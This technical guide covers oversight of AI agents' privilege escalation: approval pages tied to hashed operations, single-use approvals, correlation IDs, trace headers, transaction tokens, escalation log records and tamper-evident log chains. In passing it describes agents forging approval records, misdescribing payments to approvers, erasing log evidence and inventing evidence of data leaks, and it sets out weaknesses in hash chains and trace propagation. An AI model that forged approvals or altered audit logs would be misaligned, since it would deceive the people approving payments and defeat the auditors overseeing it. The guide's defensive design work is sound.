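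The description Ana reads on the approval page must come from the same data that is hashed. If the agent writes it, the page can show €20 while the hash covers €2,000. Every later check will succeed because the payment matches the record, even though Ana misunderstood what she was approving. Ordinary software should therefore build the page from the arguments it is about to hash, and label any explanation from the agent as the agent's own.

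A single-use approval can be used twice if two copies of a request arrive together, because both may find it unused before either marks it. The server therefore has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. When a reply is lost, the agent can't tell whether its request went through. If it tries again, the server should return the stored result of the first attempt and not make the payment twice, as the agent in Hagverdiyev's pilot did.

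The agent must have no access to the approval record, or it could forge an approval, as Baig and colleagues' agent forged its list of permitted hotels. The server can keep the records in its own database and give the agent only an identifier. Holding the identifier then doesn't let the agent use the approval for anything other than what was approved.

Checking that the browser's user is also the token's user works when Ana approves her own agent's request. If the agent requests access to Ben's invoice, Ben has to approve, so the record needs both names. The server should find Ben through the company's directory rather than letting the agent choose whom to ask. It should also check both people's permissions again when the approval is used. If Ana approves a payment recovery at ten o'clock and the company withdraws her authority before the agent acts at five past, the server should refuse the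 recovery.

This kind of approval also limits the damage from a token whose scope has grown too broad. If the server requires a new approval for every recovery, an agent that still holds payments:write next week can request another payment but can't complete it alone. This protects only the operations that require approval, so the harness should still delete the payments token once the €20 has been recovered.

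## Logging an escalation under one correlation ID

A correlation ID is an identifier that the harness creates when a task begins and that every component writes into its records of that task. Three months after the expense server recovered the €20, an auditor asks who allowed it. The harness logged the agent's request, the authorisation server logged a login and a new token, and the expense server logged a payment. These logs are on different machines, and each covers everybody's activity that afternoon, so the auditor needs the correlation ID to find the entries for Ana's task.

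Matching the records by time is a poor substitute. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that this fails when tasks overlap, software retries a request, or several agents work together. If Ana and Ben each approve a payment within a few seconds of each other, the timestamps won't show which approval belongs to which payment.

A deployment already has other identifiers, but none of them covers exactly one task:

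| Identifier | What it identifies | Why it can't stand in for the correlation ID |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | One conversation | Ana's conversation may hold two tasks, or one task may continue in another conversation |
| Token identifier | One credential | The agent gets a new token partway through the task |
| Approval identifier | One decision | Most steps of the task need no approval |
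| MCP request ID | One message to a server | The client may reuse it once the server has answered |
| Correlation ID | One task | |

A shared correlation ID is evidence that records belong together, but not that anyone permitted the actions they describe. If the agent made a second payment without approval during Ana's task, that payment would carry the same ID as the approved one. The auditor therefore has to use the contents of the records to establish whether an action was permitted.

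### How the identifier travels

Programmers have long had to follow one request through many services, mostly to find the cause of faults. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defined a common format for this in *Trace Context*. Each request carries a header called traceparent, as in this example from the MCP specification:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
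```

The first part is the version. The long second part is the trace ID, which stays the same from service to service. The third part identifies the step that made the call, and each service replaces it with the ID of its own step before calling the next service. An auditor can use the second and third parts to reconstruct which step called which. The last part indicates whether the caller may have recorded the step.

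W3C's *Trace Context publication history* lists the format as a Recommendation, W3C's term for a finished standard, in February 2020 and again in November 2021.

A trace usually covers one request, though, and a task may need several. If the harness requests Ana's approval in the evening and she answers the next morning, the second attempt will probably be a new trace. The harness therefore also needs an identifier for the whole task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample audit record for agents that call other agents, with one ID for the top-level piece of work and separate IDs for the calling step, the step it called, the assigned job and both agents.

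The task's ID can travel in baggage, a companion format for passing named values along with a request. Downstream services, some of which may belong to other companies, can read these values, so the ID should be a random string that doesn't contain Ana's name.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such records, defines common names for their fields. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agent runs and tool calls, so that two products record the model's name in the same field. They also include a field for the conversation identifier, which developers should not mistake for a task identifier. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as in development, meaning field names could change, so a company should record which version its logs follow.

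The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now specifies how to send tracing data but doesn't require anyone to send it. Its *Overview* (2026) reserves three keys in each message's metadata: traceparent, tracestate and baggage. If a client includes them, their values must follow the W3C formats. According to the MCP proposal behind this rule, traces and log correlation would break if some developers added a prefix to the key names. With fixed names, a trace can run from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next.

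Passing the identifiers on doesn't create a log. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added tracing to MCP's official Python toolkit in March, but the toolkit records nothing until a developer configures OpenTelemetry. MCP's July revision deprecated the protocol's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry and ordinary error output, and *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for the feature's removal.

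When the harness opens the approval page in Ana's browser, the browser doesn't send the harness's trace headers. So the server should store the correlation ID with the pending approval before Ana arrives, then look it up when she decides.

### Transaction tokens

Any service that handles a trace header can alter it, because nobody signs it. A proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises OAuth, puts an identifier inside a signed token. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe how it would work inside one company:

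1. Ana's request reaches the company's gateway with an ordinary access token.
2. The gateway exchanges that token at a transaction token service, which chooses a unique transaction identifier, txn.
3. The service signs a new token that contains txn, the user, a narrow scope and details that must stay fixed, such as the payment's number and amount.
4. Each internal service checks the token, passes it on unchanged and logs txn.

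The token lasts for minutes at most. A service may replace it with a narrower token but never a broader one, and the replacement must keep the same txn. An escalation therefore can't happen within one transaction. After Ana approves the recovery, the gateway must present her new access token and start a transaction with a new txn. Her task then has at least two transaction identifiers, so the correlation ID is still needed to join them.

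Transaction tokens are not yet a standard. Tulshibagwale and colleagues published the eleventh revision of the specification on 30 July 2026. The working group has reached consensus on it and plans to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December. The tokens are valid only inside one organisation's systems, so a payment service run by another company would need to receive the context another way.

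The basic design doesn't provide separate fields for an agent and the person it acts for. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that adds them. The IETF's April copy of the draft had an "actor" field for the agent and a "principal" field for the person or system that set it to work. This is one person's proposal, and its May version was due to expire on 23 November 2026.

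### What an escalation record contains

A trace of Ana's task can show that the agent called the payment tool without showing who had given it the authority. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* criticises tracing tools for this gap, and notes that OpenTelemetry can carry any data about delegated authority but doesn't define what it means. The company has to define those fields itself:

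| Field | Where its value should come from |
|---|---|
| User | The verified token |
| Agent and model version | The harness's configuration |
| Task | The correlation ID that the harness assigned |
| Authority before and after | The harness's stored grant and the tokens in use |
| Operation and its hash | The exact request that the server will carry out |
| Reason given | The agent, labelled as its own account |
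| Policy applied | The policy service, with the rule's version |
| Approver | The login on the approval page |
| Last authentication | The authorisation server |
| Outcome | The server that did or refused the work |
| Expiry | The approval record |

The agent supplies only the reason for the escalation in the log entry. The client name in an MCP message can't fill the agent field, because the sender reports that name and the protocol doesn't verify it.

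*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also calls for logging the delegation chain as it stood at the time of the call, and links to the information behind a decision. It describes those links as the most expensive part to store and search.

The harness can't reconstruct this record from the conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that when an agent rolls back or retries its work, the harness may cut or repeat parts of the transcript. The remaining text could then show an approval twice or not at all, so the harness should store outside the prompt each approval and the number of times the agent has used it.

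### Ana's refund in seven records

These are the records for a successful recovery. Each also carries the correlation ID, Ana's verified user identifier, and the agent and model version.

| Time | Written by | Event | Authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Harness | Ana asks for a summary of forty invoices | Read invoices 1 to 40 |
| 14:09:41 | Expense server | Refuses to recover payment 12 because the token lacks the scope | No change |
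| 14:09:43 | Policy service | Applies rule 7, version 3: Ana may decide if she has logged in within five minutes. Agent's reason: duplicate payment. Evidence: payments 11 and 12. Operation hash: 9c41 | No change |
| 14:11:20 | Approval page | Ana, who logged in at 14:10:55, approves operation 9c41. Approval A-31 is valid once, until 14:16:20 | No change |
| 14:11:22 | Authorisation server | Issues a token for this recovery only | Also recover payment 12 |
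| 14:11:25 | Expense server | Matches hash 9c41, marks A-31 as used and recovers €20 | Token remains, but its approval is spent |
| 14:11:26 | Harness | Deletes the payment token | Read invoices 1 to 40 |

The auditor can now see that Ana authorised the €20 recovery of payment 12, 25 seconds after she had logged in. The company had given her the authority to make that decision in version 3 of rule 7. The matching hash shows that the server carried out the operation she approved. The agent held its extra authority for about four seconds.

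The records don't show whether Ana read the page carefully or whether payment 12 was a duplicate. The evidence in the third record helps check the second point, because the auditor can look up both payments and see whether they went to different people. Without that evidence, an approval record would contain nothing suspicious even if they had.

A harness should log refusals and expired requests in the same way. Repeated refusals may be the first sign that someone has planted an instruction, and they never appear in a log of completed payments.

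### Wrong identifiers and missing records

If the model chooses the correlation ID, it may copy one from an earlier task or invent one that another task already uses. An auditor could then find Ben's approval logged under the same ID as Ana's payment. The harness should generate the ID and attach it to each call as metadata, outside the arguments that the model writes. It should do the same when it starts a sub-agent. A service that receives an ID from an outside client can keep it as a reference but should assign its own.

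Dash0, which sells monitoring software, says in *W3C Trace Context Explained* that a single service that doesn't forward the trace headers splits a trace into disconnected pieces. If the expense server dropped the correlation ID, a search for Ana's task would find her approval but not the payment. The auditor could still look for the missing records using the approval identifier and the operation hash.

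Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. Sampling is reasonable for finding slow services, but the company has to exempt escalation records from it, or the system may discard the record of the one payment that matters.

The expense server should write a record before it acts and another afterwards. If it crashes in between, the first record shows that a payment was under way and somebody needs to check the outcome. If it can't write the first record, it should refuse the payment. An alarm can then flag any increase in authority that has no earlier approval or applicable rule under the same correlation ID.

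### Keeping logs private and unaltered

A log of everything an agent does collects prompts, tool results and sometimes passwords in one place. If the coding assistant that read a file of production passwords had logged each tool result in full, its log would have contained the passwords too. Logs also combine records from every user, so they need the same ownership checks as long-term memory, and a canary test should search them too. An agent that can read old logs might find another user's data, or a hostile instruction from an invoice that somebody else processed.

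Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid services from logging a complete transaction token, because anyone who read the log could try to reuse the token. A service may instead log either a hash of the token or the token's contents without the signature. For personal data, an ordinary hash may be too weak, because a computer can quickly hash every possible account number and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays out of the log.

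An agent or an attacker with access to the log could also remove the evidence. A hash chain like the one in the prefix cache makes such changes visible:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, record n)

If someone changes the third of Ana's records, c₃ and every later value no longer match. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain, and deleting the last few records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The company should sign the values or regularly copy the latest one to a system that neither the agent nor the log's administrator controls.

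*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that detected edited, deleted, reordered and forked records in tests on synthetic data. Another design, AEGIS, holds high-risk calls for human approval and records each decision in a signed chain. Such protection is not yet routine. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no mention of signing or tamper evidence in the descriptions of the tracing systems it surveyed, and concludes that a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that a US government cybersecurity centre run by NIST has also identified audit trail integrity as a gap.

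A chain can't show that a record was true when a component wrote it. It also makes erasure harder, because deleting a record with personal data breaks every later link. The company can avoid this by storing personal content separately and putting only a keyed hash of it in the chain. It can then delete the content without breaking the chain.

### An image that "crossed into" a conversation

Business Insider reported that in September 2026 the assistant Instinct told a user that an image had "crossed into" his conversation. The company's founder called it a hallucination. NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026) names the founder as Noah Shinn and describes Instinct as an invite-only assistant that people reach by text message, WhatsApp or phone.

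Instinct's apparent admission of an isolation failure is weak evidence that one occurred. A model explains an event from whatever is in its context, which normally doesn't show which store a file came from or who owned it. It can therefore produce a plausible explanation whether or not there was a leak. A denial would have been equally weak evidence.

The founder's explanation is stronger only if records support it. A useful log would show whether the user uploaded the image, a tool generated it, or a search retrieved it, along with the file's hash and verified owner. There was probably a leak if the same file appeared earlier under another user's task, but there was none if an image tool created it during this user's task, whatever the assistant said about it.

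A similar case did lead to an investigation. Investor.bg's *Изкуственият интелект става все по-умен, а да хванеш грешките му*, a Bulgarian account of a Wall Street Journal article, describes how Chad Olson of Minneapolis received summaries from his Gemini-based assistant of emails he didn't recognise, in which a woman named Priscilla was supposedly asking him to buy rum and whisky. When he asked which account the emails came from, the assistant gave an address that wasn't his.

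Olson reasonably suspected that he was seeing a stranger's mail. Google investigated and said that the account was inactive and the people who had supposedly written to him did not exist. If so, the assistant invented both the messages and the evidence of a leak. Olson couldn't have confirmed this by questioning the assistant further, and outsiders still have to trust Google's reading of its own records.

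### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

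These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

An agent that only summarises invoices and recovers duplicate payments probably isn't high-risk. It could become high-risk if the company also used it to evaluate employees from their expenses. Even then, Article 12 doesn't prescribe a correlation ID or the fields of an escalation record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that standards bodies define minimum evidence for each sector. It also calls for field experiments on whether audit trails change people's behaviour.
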